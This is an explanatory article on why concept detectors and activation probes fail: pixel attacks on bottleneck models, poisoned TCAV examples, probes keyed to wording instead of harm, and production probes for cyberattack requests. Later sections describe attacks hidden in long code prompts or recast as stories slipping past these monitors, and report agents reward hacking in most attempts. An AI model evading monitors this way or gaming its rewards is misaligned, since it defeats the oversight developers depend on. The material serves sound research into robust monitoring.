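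The same detector can be very accurate on ordinary images. In an invented example, every weight is +0.01 and b is zero. Each input averages 0.05 when the concept is present and −0.05 when it is absent, with independent, normally distributed variation that has a standard deviation of 0.5. A single input correctly indicates whether the concept is present only 54% of the time. But the weighted sum averages 0.5 or −0.5 with a standard deviation of only 0.16, so the detector is right 99.9% of the time. Adding 0.1 to every input, a fifth of the ordinary variation, makes the detector misclassify 99.9% of the images without the concept.

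Random changes move z far less than deliberate ones because they mostly cancel out. If each input rises or falls by 0.1 at random, z typically moves by about 0.03, a thirtieth of the deliberate shift. A test with random noise can therefore miss the weakness.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed this explanation and tested it on a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. Changing every pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised the classifier's error rate from 1.6% to 99%, although people can still read the altered digits.

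In a deep network, the concept score is a nonlinear function of the pixels. For a very small change, the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels replaces w, and the largest shift in the score is roughly e times the sum of the absolute gradients. This approximation can be poor. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the networks it tested behaved less linearly along adversarial directions than along random ones. Later studies of concept detectors therefore take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

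### Erasing, adding and scrambling concepts

In *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, Sinha, Huai and colleagues attacked concept bottleneck models by searching for pixel changes that alter the predicted concepts but leave the predicted label unchanged. A doctor might then see the correct severity grade next to a false report of a bone spur. The researchers warn that such an error could lead to unnecessary medicine or surgery, and that the unchanged grade would make it hard to notice.

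An erasure attack removes a concept the model had detected, an introduction attack adds concepts it hadn't, and a confounding attack does both. Sinha and colleagues tried these on the bird photographs and on handwritten digits with 12 concepts, ten for the digit and two for straight and curved lines. They also used the knee X-rays, but left out introduction attacks there because every X-ray concept has a value on a continuous scale. They drew 500 test images from each dataset and skipped any with a wrong label or poor concept predictions.

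The limit on the change to any pixel was 0.2 for birds, 30 for digits and 10 for X-rays. The paper doesn't explain the units of the last two. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the range assumed in its formula, 0.2 is a fifth of that range, which a person might well notice. The reported settings for erasure also conflict with the results. With 1,000 steps of 0.0001, a pixel could change by at most 0.1, so raising the limit from 0.2 to 0.4 should have made no difference, yet the success rate on birds rose from 65% to 99%. The true size of the changes is therefore uncertain.

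The table gives the percentage of targeted concepts that the attack erased. Hybrid training trains only the concept part for the first half of the run, then the whole model. The methods in the last two rows also include adversarial training, the defence that Sinha and colleagues propose.

| Training | Digits | Birds | X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 67% | 66% | 62% |
| Sequential | 44% | 56% | 54% |
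| Hybrid | 51% | 59% | 54% |
| Joint, with adversarial training | 22% | 32% | 5% |
| Hybrid, with adversarial training | 18% | 23% | 1% |

Without concept scores, the search erased at most 4% of concepts in the joint models. The high success rates therefore depend on targeting the concept, as in the linear example.

For birds and digits, a concept counted as erased once its score fell below 0.5. A fall from 0.51 to 0.49 therefore counted as much as one from 0.99 to 0.01, although the smaller one barely changes what the label layer receives. The X-ray test was stricter because it required a concept's value to change by more than 2, which is roughly two standard deviations if the scale is the one Koh and colleagues used.

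The introduction attack made the joint bird model detect false concepts equal to 33% of the number it had originally detected, while 92% of the original ones remained. On digits, the false concepts equaled 114% of the original number.

Sinha and colleagues compared the lists of detected concepts before and after the confounding attack, dividing the number of concepts on both lists by the number on either. The joint bird model scored 0.20. If each list had 30 concepts, they would share only ten, so a user would see the same species with a largely different explanation.

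### What adversarial training recovered and cost

Adversarial training adds altered images to the training data. For each image x, Sinha and colleagues look for a nearby image x̃ with a high concept loss, and then minimise

label loss + λ × concept loss on x + α × concept loss on x̃

They repeat the search as the model changes, so the altered images keep targeting its current weaknesses.

For a linear detector, no search is necessary. As Goodfellow and colleagues show, the worst change to an image that has the concept lowers z by exactly e Σ|wᵢ|, so its loss becomes

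−log sigmoid(z − e Σ |wᵢ|)

Adversarial training discourages detectors that add up many weak signals. In the invented example, the 1,000 small weights give an average z of 0.5 when the concept is present, and the worst change lowers it to −0.5. Suppose one strong input is also available, equal to 1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent. A weight of 0.5 on that input alone also gives a z of 0.5, but the worst change lowers it only to 0.45. However, if no input is that reliable, ignoring the weak ones makes the detector less accurate on ordinary images.

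Something similar may have happened with the birds. The table gives errors on unaltered test images. X-ray errors are again root-mean-square errors.

| Training | Bird species | Bird concepts | X-ray grade | X-ray concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 19% | 13% | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Joint, with adversarial training | 27% | 19% | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Hybrid | 21% | 11% | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Hybrid, with adversarial training | 28% | 18% | 0.45 | 0.53 |

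The bird models made about a third more mistakes about species with adversarial training than without it, although the paper calls the errors with and without this training similar. On X-rays, adversarial training raised the grade error and slightly lowered the concept error. On digits, the label error was at most 2% in every model.

The protection held up fairly well against larger changes. When the limit on pixel changes in the bird images rose from 0.2 to 0.5, erasure succeeded against the adversarially trained hybrid model 36% of the time, up from 23%. The joint model without the defence lost 99% of its targeted concepts at the higher limit. The results for added concepts are less clear, because two tables give different figures for the defended hybrid bird model at the same limit (23% and 7%). Sinha and colleagues tested the defence only with their own attacks, and other attacks might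 find changes that theirs missed.

Adversarial training doesn't always reduce ordinary accuracy. In a network for handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues found that it lowered the error on unaltered images from 0.94% to 0.84%. In the same kind of network, it cut the error on adversarial inputs from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same maximum size left that error at 86% to 90%, which again shows that random changes differ greatly from deliberate ones. The adversarially trained network was still overconfident in its wrong answers, giving them an average probability of 81%.

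### A defence that measures distance between concept scores

*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) distinguishes changes to the input from changes to the concept scores themselves. Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, proposes a defence against the latter called SPECTRA. If the label layer is linear and currently prefers species y to species t by a lead of m, the smallest change to the concept scores that removes this lead has length

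m / ‖w_t − w_y‖

where w_t and w_y are the two species' weights and the double bars denote the length of a vector. SPECTRA adds a loss term that rewards the model for increasing this distance. Sridhar trained it on 15 bird species with 312 concepts and reports that the smallest change needed to alter the label rose from 0.46 to over 4,200, at a cost of 2.2% in accuracy.

The second figure can't be right for a working classifier. Every concept score lies between 0 and 1, so two lists of 312 scores can be at most √312, or about 17.7, apart. If the model assigns two birds to different species, replacing one bird's scores with the other's changes the label, so the smallest change that does this can't be longer than 17.7. One possible cause of the error is the paper's formula for several species, which requires the model's output for the new species to exceed its output for each of the others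 by an exact amount. An attack only has to make that output the highest, which can take a much shorter change.

The argument from concept scores to pixels is also weak. Sridhar proves that a change to the pixels must be at least as large as the resulting change in the scores divided by L, the fastest rate at which the scores can change with the pixels. But L can be very large in an image network, and then the proof doesn't rule out tiny pixel changes that cause large score changes. The figure of 4,200 came from the formula for concept scores, not from attacks on pixels.

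### Joint training or fitting afterwards

In theory, joint training could make a detector more or less robust. Robustness depends on how far the detector's score z is from the threshold compared with how far a small input change can move it. Doubling every weight in a linear detector with b = 0 doubles both distances, so the detector becomes more confident but no more robust. A concept loss rewards scores far from the threshold but doesn't limit how sensitive those scores are to the pixels.

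Sinha and colleagues conclude that joint training makes concepts easier to attack than sequential training does, and suggest that the label loss leads detectors to use features that merely correlate with the label. The erasure results are consistent with this conclusion, though the difference is large only on digits. In the confounding attack on X-rays, however, concept values moved less in the joint model (0.57 on average) than in the sequential one (1.06).

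Before any attack, the joint bird model already had a higher concept error than the sequential one (13% versus 7%). The joint model's concept loss had a weight of only 0.001, which may have made its detectors easier to fool. Both methods train the network to predict concepts, so the comparison tests how the label loss affects the detectors but gives no evidence about probes fitted to an ordinary network.

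*Exploring the Impact of Conceptual Bottlenecks on Adversarial Robustness* (Rasheed, Abdelhamid and colleagues, 2024) found that bottleneck models, especially sequentially trained ones, were more robust than ordinary image networks. This finding and Sinha's can both be true, because a model can keep the right label while its concept scores change. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that Rasheed's group measured whether the final label changed, while Sinha's group measured whether the concepts did.

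Zhang and colleagues compared an ordinary classifier with a bottleneck fitted afterwards to the same kind of pretrained network. They used a generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers into an image, and changed either those numbers or named concepts within the generator. On birds, the bottleneck's label changed more often than the classifier's at every size of change, but only one difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. On RIVAL-10, a set of ten easily distinguished classes, both models' labels almost never changed.

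Under deliberate attacks on the generated birds, the bottleneck was more robust than the ordinary classifier when the attack changed the random numbers, but less robust when it changed the concepts.

Because a failed attack doesn't prove that no harmful change exists, Zhang and colleagues also used randomised smoothing, which can give a guarantee. It adds random noise to the input many times and takes the model's most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the most common answer has probability p₁ and the runner-up has probability p₂, then no change shorter than

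R = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

can alter the result. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a normal curve. With σ = 0.1, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, R is about 0.13. In practice, researchers estimate the probabilities from samples, so the guarantee holds only with a stated level of confidence. On birds, the ordinary classifier generally had larger guaranteed distances than the bottleneck for changes to the generator's random numbers.

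Zhang and colleagues kept the pretrained networks frozen and note that models trained end to end may behave differently, so their study doesn't show whether joint training helps. To test this directly, researchers could train one network jointly with a detector and another on the main task alone, fitting a detector to the second network afterwards. They would then attack both detectors using the same images and the same limit on pixel changes. The detectors would also need matching accuracy on unaltered images, because otherwise a weak detector could be mistaken for evidence against the training method.

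### Tampering with the examples that define a concept

An attacker can also leave the network and its inputs alone and alter the images from which researchers learn what a concept looks like. Brown and Kvinge (2021), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, did this to a method called testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). To find out whether stripes matter to a network's recognition of zebras, TCAV fits a linear probe that separates the activations of striped images from those of random ones. It then takes the probe's direction v and computes

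sensitivity = (gradient of the zebra score with respect to the activations) · v

for images that the network classifies as zebras. A positive average means that moving the activations towards "striped" makes the network more confident that it has a zebra.

An invented example shows how altering the example images can change a probe's result. Suppose random images average (0, 0) in activation space and striped ones average (2, 0). The probe's direction, which runs from the first average to the second, is (1, 0) when scaled to length 1. If the gradient of the zebra score is also (1, 0), the sensitivity is 1. If someone then alters the striped images so that they average (0.2, 0.6), the direction becomes about (0.32, 0.95) and the sensitivity falls to 0.32, although the network uses stripes as before.

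Brown and Kvinge used 40 striped images and changed each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, about 3%. They chose changes that moved the images' activations towards the average for unrelated images. In one layer of an unmodified network, the score for stripes fell from 0.69 to 0.29, and in another from 0.90 to 0.39. They also made an irrelevant concept look important. After they altered photographs of corgis so that their activations resembled those of honeycomb textures, TCAV rated corgis as important for recognising honeycombs.

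| | Altered input | Altered concept examples |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker changes | The image that the model is judging | The images that define the concept |
| What goes wrong | That image's concept scores | The probe's direction |
| How far the error spreads | One image | Every later use of the probe |
| Possible defence | Adversarial training | Protecting and checking the examples |

The attacker needs access to the concept examples, but not necessarily to the network. Brown and Kvinge altered striped images using one network, and these images also lowered the scores in two others with different designs, in all but one of the layers they tested. The attacker also did not have to know which explanation method the victim used. The same kind of tampering disrupted a method that generates pictures of what activates a neuron, because that method relies on a linear probe too.

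Checking the probe by eye may not reveal that its examples were altered. When Brown and Kvinge visualised the directions learned from altered examples, the images still resembled the original concepts apart from some strange colours. Comparing the example files with a trusted copy would reveal only tampering that happened after the copy was made.

Random noise on the examples also affected the TCAV scores, which suggests that accidental differences in image quality between the concept examples and the network's usual inputs could distort an explanation. Using more examples might help. *Birds look like cars* (2025) studies networks that explain a prediction by its similarity to stored prototypes, and reports that manipulating the prototypes doesn't work on bottleneck models because their training is stricter. Those models learn each concept from labels across the whole training set, whereas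 Brown and Kvinge's probe depended on 40 images.

Tampering would do more damage if developers used the probe in training. A false TCAV score misleads only the person who reads it, but a tampered probe in a loss, reward or filter would also change what the network learns.

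## Language-model probes that learn the wrong feature

A probe can fail even when nobody is trying to fool it. If another feature usually accompanies the concept in the probe's training data, the probe can score almost perfectly by detecting that feature instead, and the mistake shows only on data where one appears without the other. Probes for malicious requests that were more than 98% accurate on familiar data have missed most of the malicious requests in other datasets. Training a model against such a probe changes how often the accompanying feature appears and can leave the concept almost unchanged.

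### Random labels as a test of memorisation

A probe for parts of speech can label "dog" correctly just by recognising the word, which is nearly always a noun, even if the activations contain no information about grammar. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured how well different probes can use this shortcut on ELMo, an early language model.

They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the 45 real ones, drawn at the frequencies of ordinary text. "Dog" might become a preposition, and it keeps that tag wherever it appears. Since these tags have nothing to do with grammar, a probe can predict them only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang call this a control task and define

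selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same, with dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger network beat the linear probe by only 0.1 points on the real tags, but by more than 21 points on the random tags. The larger network's high accuracy on the real tags is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Dropout, then the most popular way to keep probes simple, didn't help, but cutting the hidden layer to ten units did.

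Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may have been more accurate on the first layer only because words are easier to identify there.

Later papers disputed the design of control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, whereas a control task gives it the same tag everywhere. The best strategy for the control task is then to memorise each word's tag, which makes it unlike the real task. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring the number of bits needed to transmit the labels with the probe's help, which penalises complicated probes without the tuning that selectivity requires.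 In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that prompts the language model instead of fitting a classifier got 74.48% of the random tags right. It ranked worst in the comparison by selectivity, although the paper's other tests suggested that it was the best probe.

Researchers can design a control task to test for a suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning will lead to a correct direct answer. Early positions in the reasoning succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well using position alone. As a control, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations at the same position, which preserves the relationship between position and success but removes any other relationship between the activations and the labels. Probes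 trained on the real labels beat those trained on the shuffled labels by an average AUC of 0.28 on a Llama model and 0.26 on a Qwen model, so they were using more than position.

Designing a control task requires guessing which shortcut a probe might use. Random word tags show how much a probe could memorise, but a simple probe with high selectivity may still rely on a feature that nobody thought to control for.

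### Truth probes and the word "not"

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested probes that predict whether a statement is true. The probes did well on the kinds of statement used to fit them, but their accuracy often fell to about chance on negated statements.

An invented example shows how a probe can learn the wrong feature. One activation is positive for true statements and negative for false ones. Another is positive if the two places named in the sentence belong together, whatever the sentence claims about them.

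| Statement | True? | Activations | Score from a probe fitted without negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | (1, 2) | 5 |
| Paris is in Spain | No | (−1, −2) | −5 |
| Paris is not in Spain | Yes | (1, −2) | −3 |
| Paris is not in France | No | (−1, 2) | 3 |

In the first two rows, both activations separate true from false, and the probe with the largest margin weights them in the ratio 1 to 2. Kumar and colleagues proved that the same mixing occurs in concept removal. On the negated statements, the second activation predicts the opposite of the truth and outweighs the first, so the probe is always wrong. If the fitting data include all four statements, the probe learns to use only the first activation, because only that one predicts truth across all of them.

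In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) found a similar structure in several language models. One direction separates true from false statements whether or not they are negated, and another reverses when the statement is negated. Probes fitted to both kinds of statement generalised much better. So the models did represent truth in a form that covers negation, but the data used to fit the first probes did not favour that form over others.

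### Malicious requests and their wording

Developers also want probes that flag malicious requests. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained such probes on the last token's activations in seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The harmless examples came from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, and the malicious ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The probes correctly classified at least 98.8% of new examples from the same datasets. The researchers then tested them on harmless requests from Dolly and malicious ones from HarmBench and AdvBench.

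| Model and malicious training set | Accuracy, same datasets | Dolly requests wrongly flagged | HarmBench requests caught | AdvBench requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B, BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 16.0% | 30.5% | 43.4% |
| Qwen 14B, ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 11.0% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama 70B, BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 14.4% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| Llama 70B, ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 5.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

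Even the best probe missed more than half of the malicious requests in AdvBench. In four of the seven models, including the two in the table, the probe fitted to ForbiddenQuestions flagged Dolly's harmless requests more often than the malicious requests in either test set. A different threshold might recover some of the loss, and AUCs would show how much.

The form of the requests is a likely cause. Alpaca consists mostly of instructions, while the two malicious training sets consist mostly of questions. A probe can separate Alpaca from the malicious sets by learning to classify questions as malicious. AdvBench is full of instructions, which such a probe would classify as harmless.

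Wang and colleagues tested whether wording alone could explain the high accuracy by fitting a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, to the same kinds of dataset. Its accuracy was between 84% and 100%, and mostly above 95%. Near-perfect accuracy on these datasets is therefore no evidence that a probe detects harm, although this result doesn't prove that the probes used the same words.

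The next test separated wording from meaning. The researchers fitted probes to malicious requests from four datasets, then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content while keeping the sentence structure. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The new requests are harmless, but the probes classified only 8% to 37% of them as harmless. Odd wording may explain some of these errors, because the instructions asked GPT-4o for replacements that sound like the originals and gave "lauder clothes" for "launder money" as an example.

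When GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless requests so that they no longer followed the malicious template, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes depend on the template. The result fits that explanation, but a probe that labels every unfamiliar request harmless would do equally well, and the misses on HarmBench and AdvBench look much like the errors such a probe would make. Paraphrasing the malicious requests as well would distinguish the two explanations.

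Single words also affected the probes' results. On XSTest, which contains harmless requests with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process, the false-alarm rate was 40% to 80%. Changing the layer or the type of classifier did not solve the problem. Probes on the first layer, where the model has done little processing, already reached 94% to 98% on familiar datasets.

When asked directly whether a request was safe, three of the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time on both harmless and malicious datasets. The models therefore contained the information needed to recognise harm, but the probes had learned an easier feature instead.

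### Probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind has put probes that detect cyberattack requests into its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes which changes in the input made the probes fail. Unlike the data in the negation and bomb examples, the training data for these probes included harmless requests that look like attacks, such as a question about how a well-known data breach happened. It also included conversations that turn malicious only after several messages, and comparable harmless ones.

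Long prompts caused the largest failure. The researchers trained most of the probes on short requests, then hid attacks in prompts filled with code. The harmless prompts of this kind averaged more than 900,000 tokens. A linear probe that averages its scores over all tokens missed 99% of the hidden attacks.

If each of the 100 tokens in an attack scores 5 and each of 900,000 tokens of ordinary code scores −1, the average is almost exactly −1. Taking the highest token score instead gives 5 and finds the attack, but it can also flag harmless prompts. If one harmless token in a million scores 5 by chance, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance of containing at least one such token.

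One solution is to average the scores within every window of ten neighbouring tokens and take the highest average. A window with one stray score of 5 and nine scores of −1 averages only −0.4, while a window inside the attack still averages 5. Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that works this way but also weights some tokens in each window more than others.

| Detector | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-message attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Reworded attacks missed |
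|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average of all tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Attention, highest scores | 44.0% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 0.8% | 3.9% |
| Attention, fitted to long prompts too | 1.2% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 3.3% | 35.5% |
| Ten-token windows (selected) | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

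Jailbreaks are tricks, such as added strings of text, for getting a model to answer a request it should refuse. For the last column, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each attack as part of a story, and a second check confirmed that the model's reply to the rewritten attack was still harmful.

The windows solved the problem of length without requiring more training resources. Fitting an attention probe to long prompts worked about as well but required 22 times the training resources. An automated search over about 2,500 designs also found a probe that handled long prompts. None of these designs solved the other problems. The selected probe still missed more than two fifths of the reworded attacks and a quarter of the multi-message attacks, even though its training data included multi-message attacks.

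The detector that took the highest scores missed the fewest attacks, but it also flagged 70% of the harmless multi-message conversations about security. In their combined error figure, the researchers weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because real attacks are rare. This detector's combined error was among the worst, at 21.9% compared with 2.6% for the selected probe.

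Harmless lookalikes in the training data probably helped. The selected probe flagged 6.7% of the short lookalikes in the test set, about half as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash did. By contrast, the probes in *False Sense of Security* flagged 40% to 80% of the requests in XSTest. However, the two tests differ, and Kramár and colleagues didn't train the same probe without the lookalikes.

They also combined the probe with a language model. The probe classifies the clear cases and passes the rest, about 8% of requests, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This gave a lower error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars overlap. Such a combination is most useful when the two models make different mistakes. It can't correct the probe's high-confidence errors, because those requests never reach the language model.

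### Monitors for reward hacking

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) applies probes to cheating by AI agents. Goodfire counted reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts by three open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max), depending on the model and benchmark. The count is broad, since it includes reasoning about hidden tests and copying a remembered solution after being told to solve the problem independently.

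The researchers wrote simple code examples, took the difference between the average activations on two groups of them, and used it as a direction for reward hacking. They then tested whether this direction represented a real concept or a spurious correlation, in part by searching internet text for the passages that scored highest on it. One passage describes manufacturers who design computers to be fast only during speed tests. Another describes an image-processing network that hid information in its output that it could retrieve later.

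These passages contain little code, so the direction can't just reflect a quirk of the code examples. But they are all about cheating, so the direction might also respond when an agent discusses a loophole and decides not to use it, or when it reads a warning against cheating. A stricter test would compare pairs of attempts in which the agent discusses the loophole both times but uses it only once.

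Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, reports that its probes catch hacks missed by language models that read the agents' reasoning, and that they generalise well beyond their training data. Developers who want to use the probes in training also need to know how often they flag honest attempts. This is easy to overlook because the rate of cheating is high. Suppose a probe catches 90% of hacks and flags 10% of honest attempts. If half of all attempts are hacks, 90% of its alarms are correct, but if only 1% are hacks, that falls to about 8%. A penalty would then fall mostly on honest work.

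Most monitoring still relies on text. Language models now commonly review an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a UK AI Security Institute (AISI) report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026). They find that many of the properties this monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) argues that monitoring activations has become more urgent because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

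Less informative text would also make probes harder to check. Researchers found the failures above by comparing probe scores with requests that anyone could read and understand. If a model's plan never appears in its text, researchers have no label to compare with the score.

### What the wrong feature does in training

An invented example shows what happens when a probe with this weakness is used in training. Half of a model's replies are harmful. An alarming word appears in 95% of the harmful replies and 5% of the harmless ones. The probe adds 2 to its score for the word and only 0.5 for harm. Its AUC is 0.998 because the word and the harm rarely occur without each other.

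The developer subtracts the probe's score from the reward and makes this penalty as strong as the one for departing from the original model. The formula for the best attainable model then divides each reply's probability by e raised to the score. If the replies otherwise earn equal rewards, their shares change as follows.

| Reply | Score | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with the word | 2.5 | 47.5% | 7.3% |
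| Harmful, without the word | 0.5 | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Harmless, with the word | 2 | 2.5% | 0.6% |
| Harmless, without the word | 0 | 47.5% | 89.2% |

Harmful replies fall overall from 50% to about 10%, but mildly worded harmful replies become slightly more common, and the model nearly stops giving harmless answers that need the word "kill", such as how to kill a frozen program. The probe's AUC on the new replies is still 0.998, so it doesn't reveal either problem.

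The probe scored every reply exactly as it had before training, so the model didn't have to evade it for this to happen. A filter would make the same mistake by discarding harmless text that contains the word and keeping harmful text that is mildly worded. Similarly, a probe for bold text in preference data also reduced other formatting.

### Checks before training

A developer can look for such a weakness before the probe influences anything.

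| Check | Sign of a problem | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fit a word-counting classifier to the same data | It does about as well as the probe, as naive Bayes did on malicious requests | Shortcuts that don't depend on particular words |
| Fit the probe to random labels | High accuracy, such as the 92.8% for ELMo | Features that really do accompany the concept |
| Change the meaning and keep the wording | The score stays the same, as with "bomb" and "bread" | Shortcuts that change along with the meaning |
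| Change the wording and keep the meaning | The score changes, as with attacks rewritten as stories | Shortcuts that survive the rewriting |
| Test on new sources, lengths and formats | Performance collapses, as it did on AdvBench and on long prompts | Shortcuts that the new data share |
| Read the texts with the highest scores | They have something else in common | Closely related concepts, such as discussing cheating |
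| Add or remove the probe's direction in the model | The effect is no larger than for a random direction | Mixtures of the concept with something else |

The pairs that keep either wording or meaning fixed are the most informative, because they distinguish the concept from a specific alternative. Adding such pairs to the fitting data can also repair the probe. In the Paris example, adding negated statements removes the shortcut. The developer then needs new pairs for the final test, preferably based on a different shortcut, because a probe that has learned to ignore "not" may still depend on whether a request is a question.

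Interventions on activations are harder to interpret. In the Countdown experiment, before training, adding the probe's direction had no more effect on accuracy than adding a random one. This could have served as a warning, but the test was small, and a probe can detect a concept correctly even if the model doesn't use the probe's direction. A failed intervention is therefore a reason to run more tests on matched pairs, but it doesn't prove that the probe detects the wrong feature.
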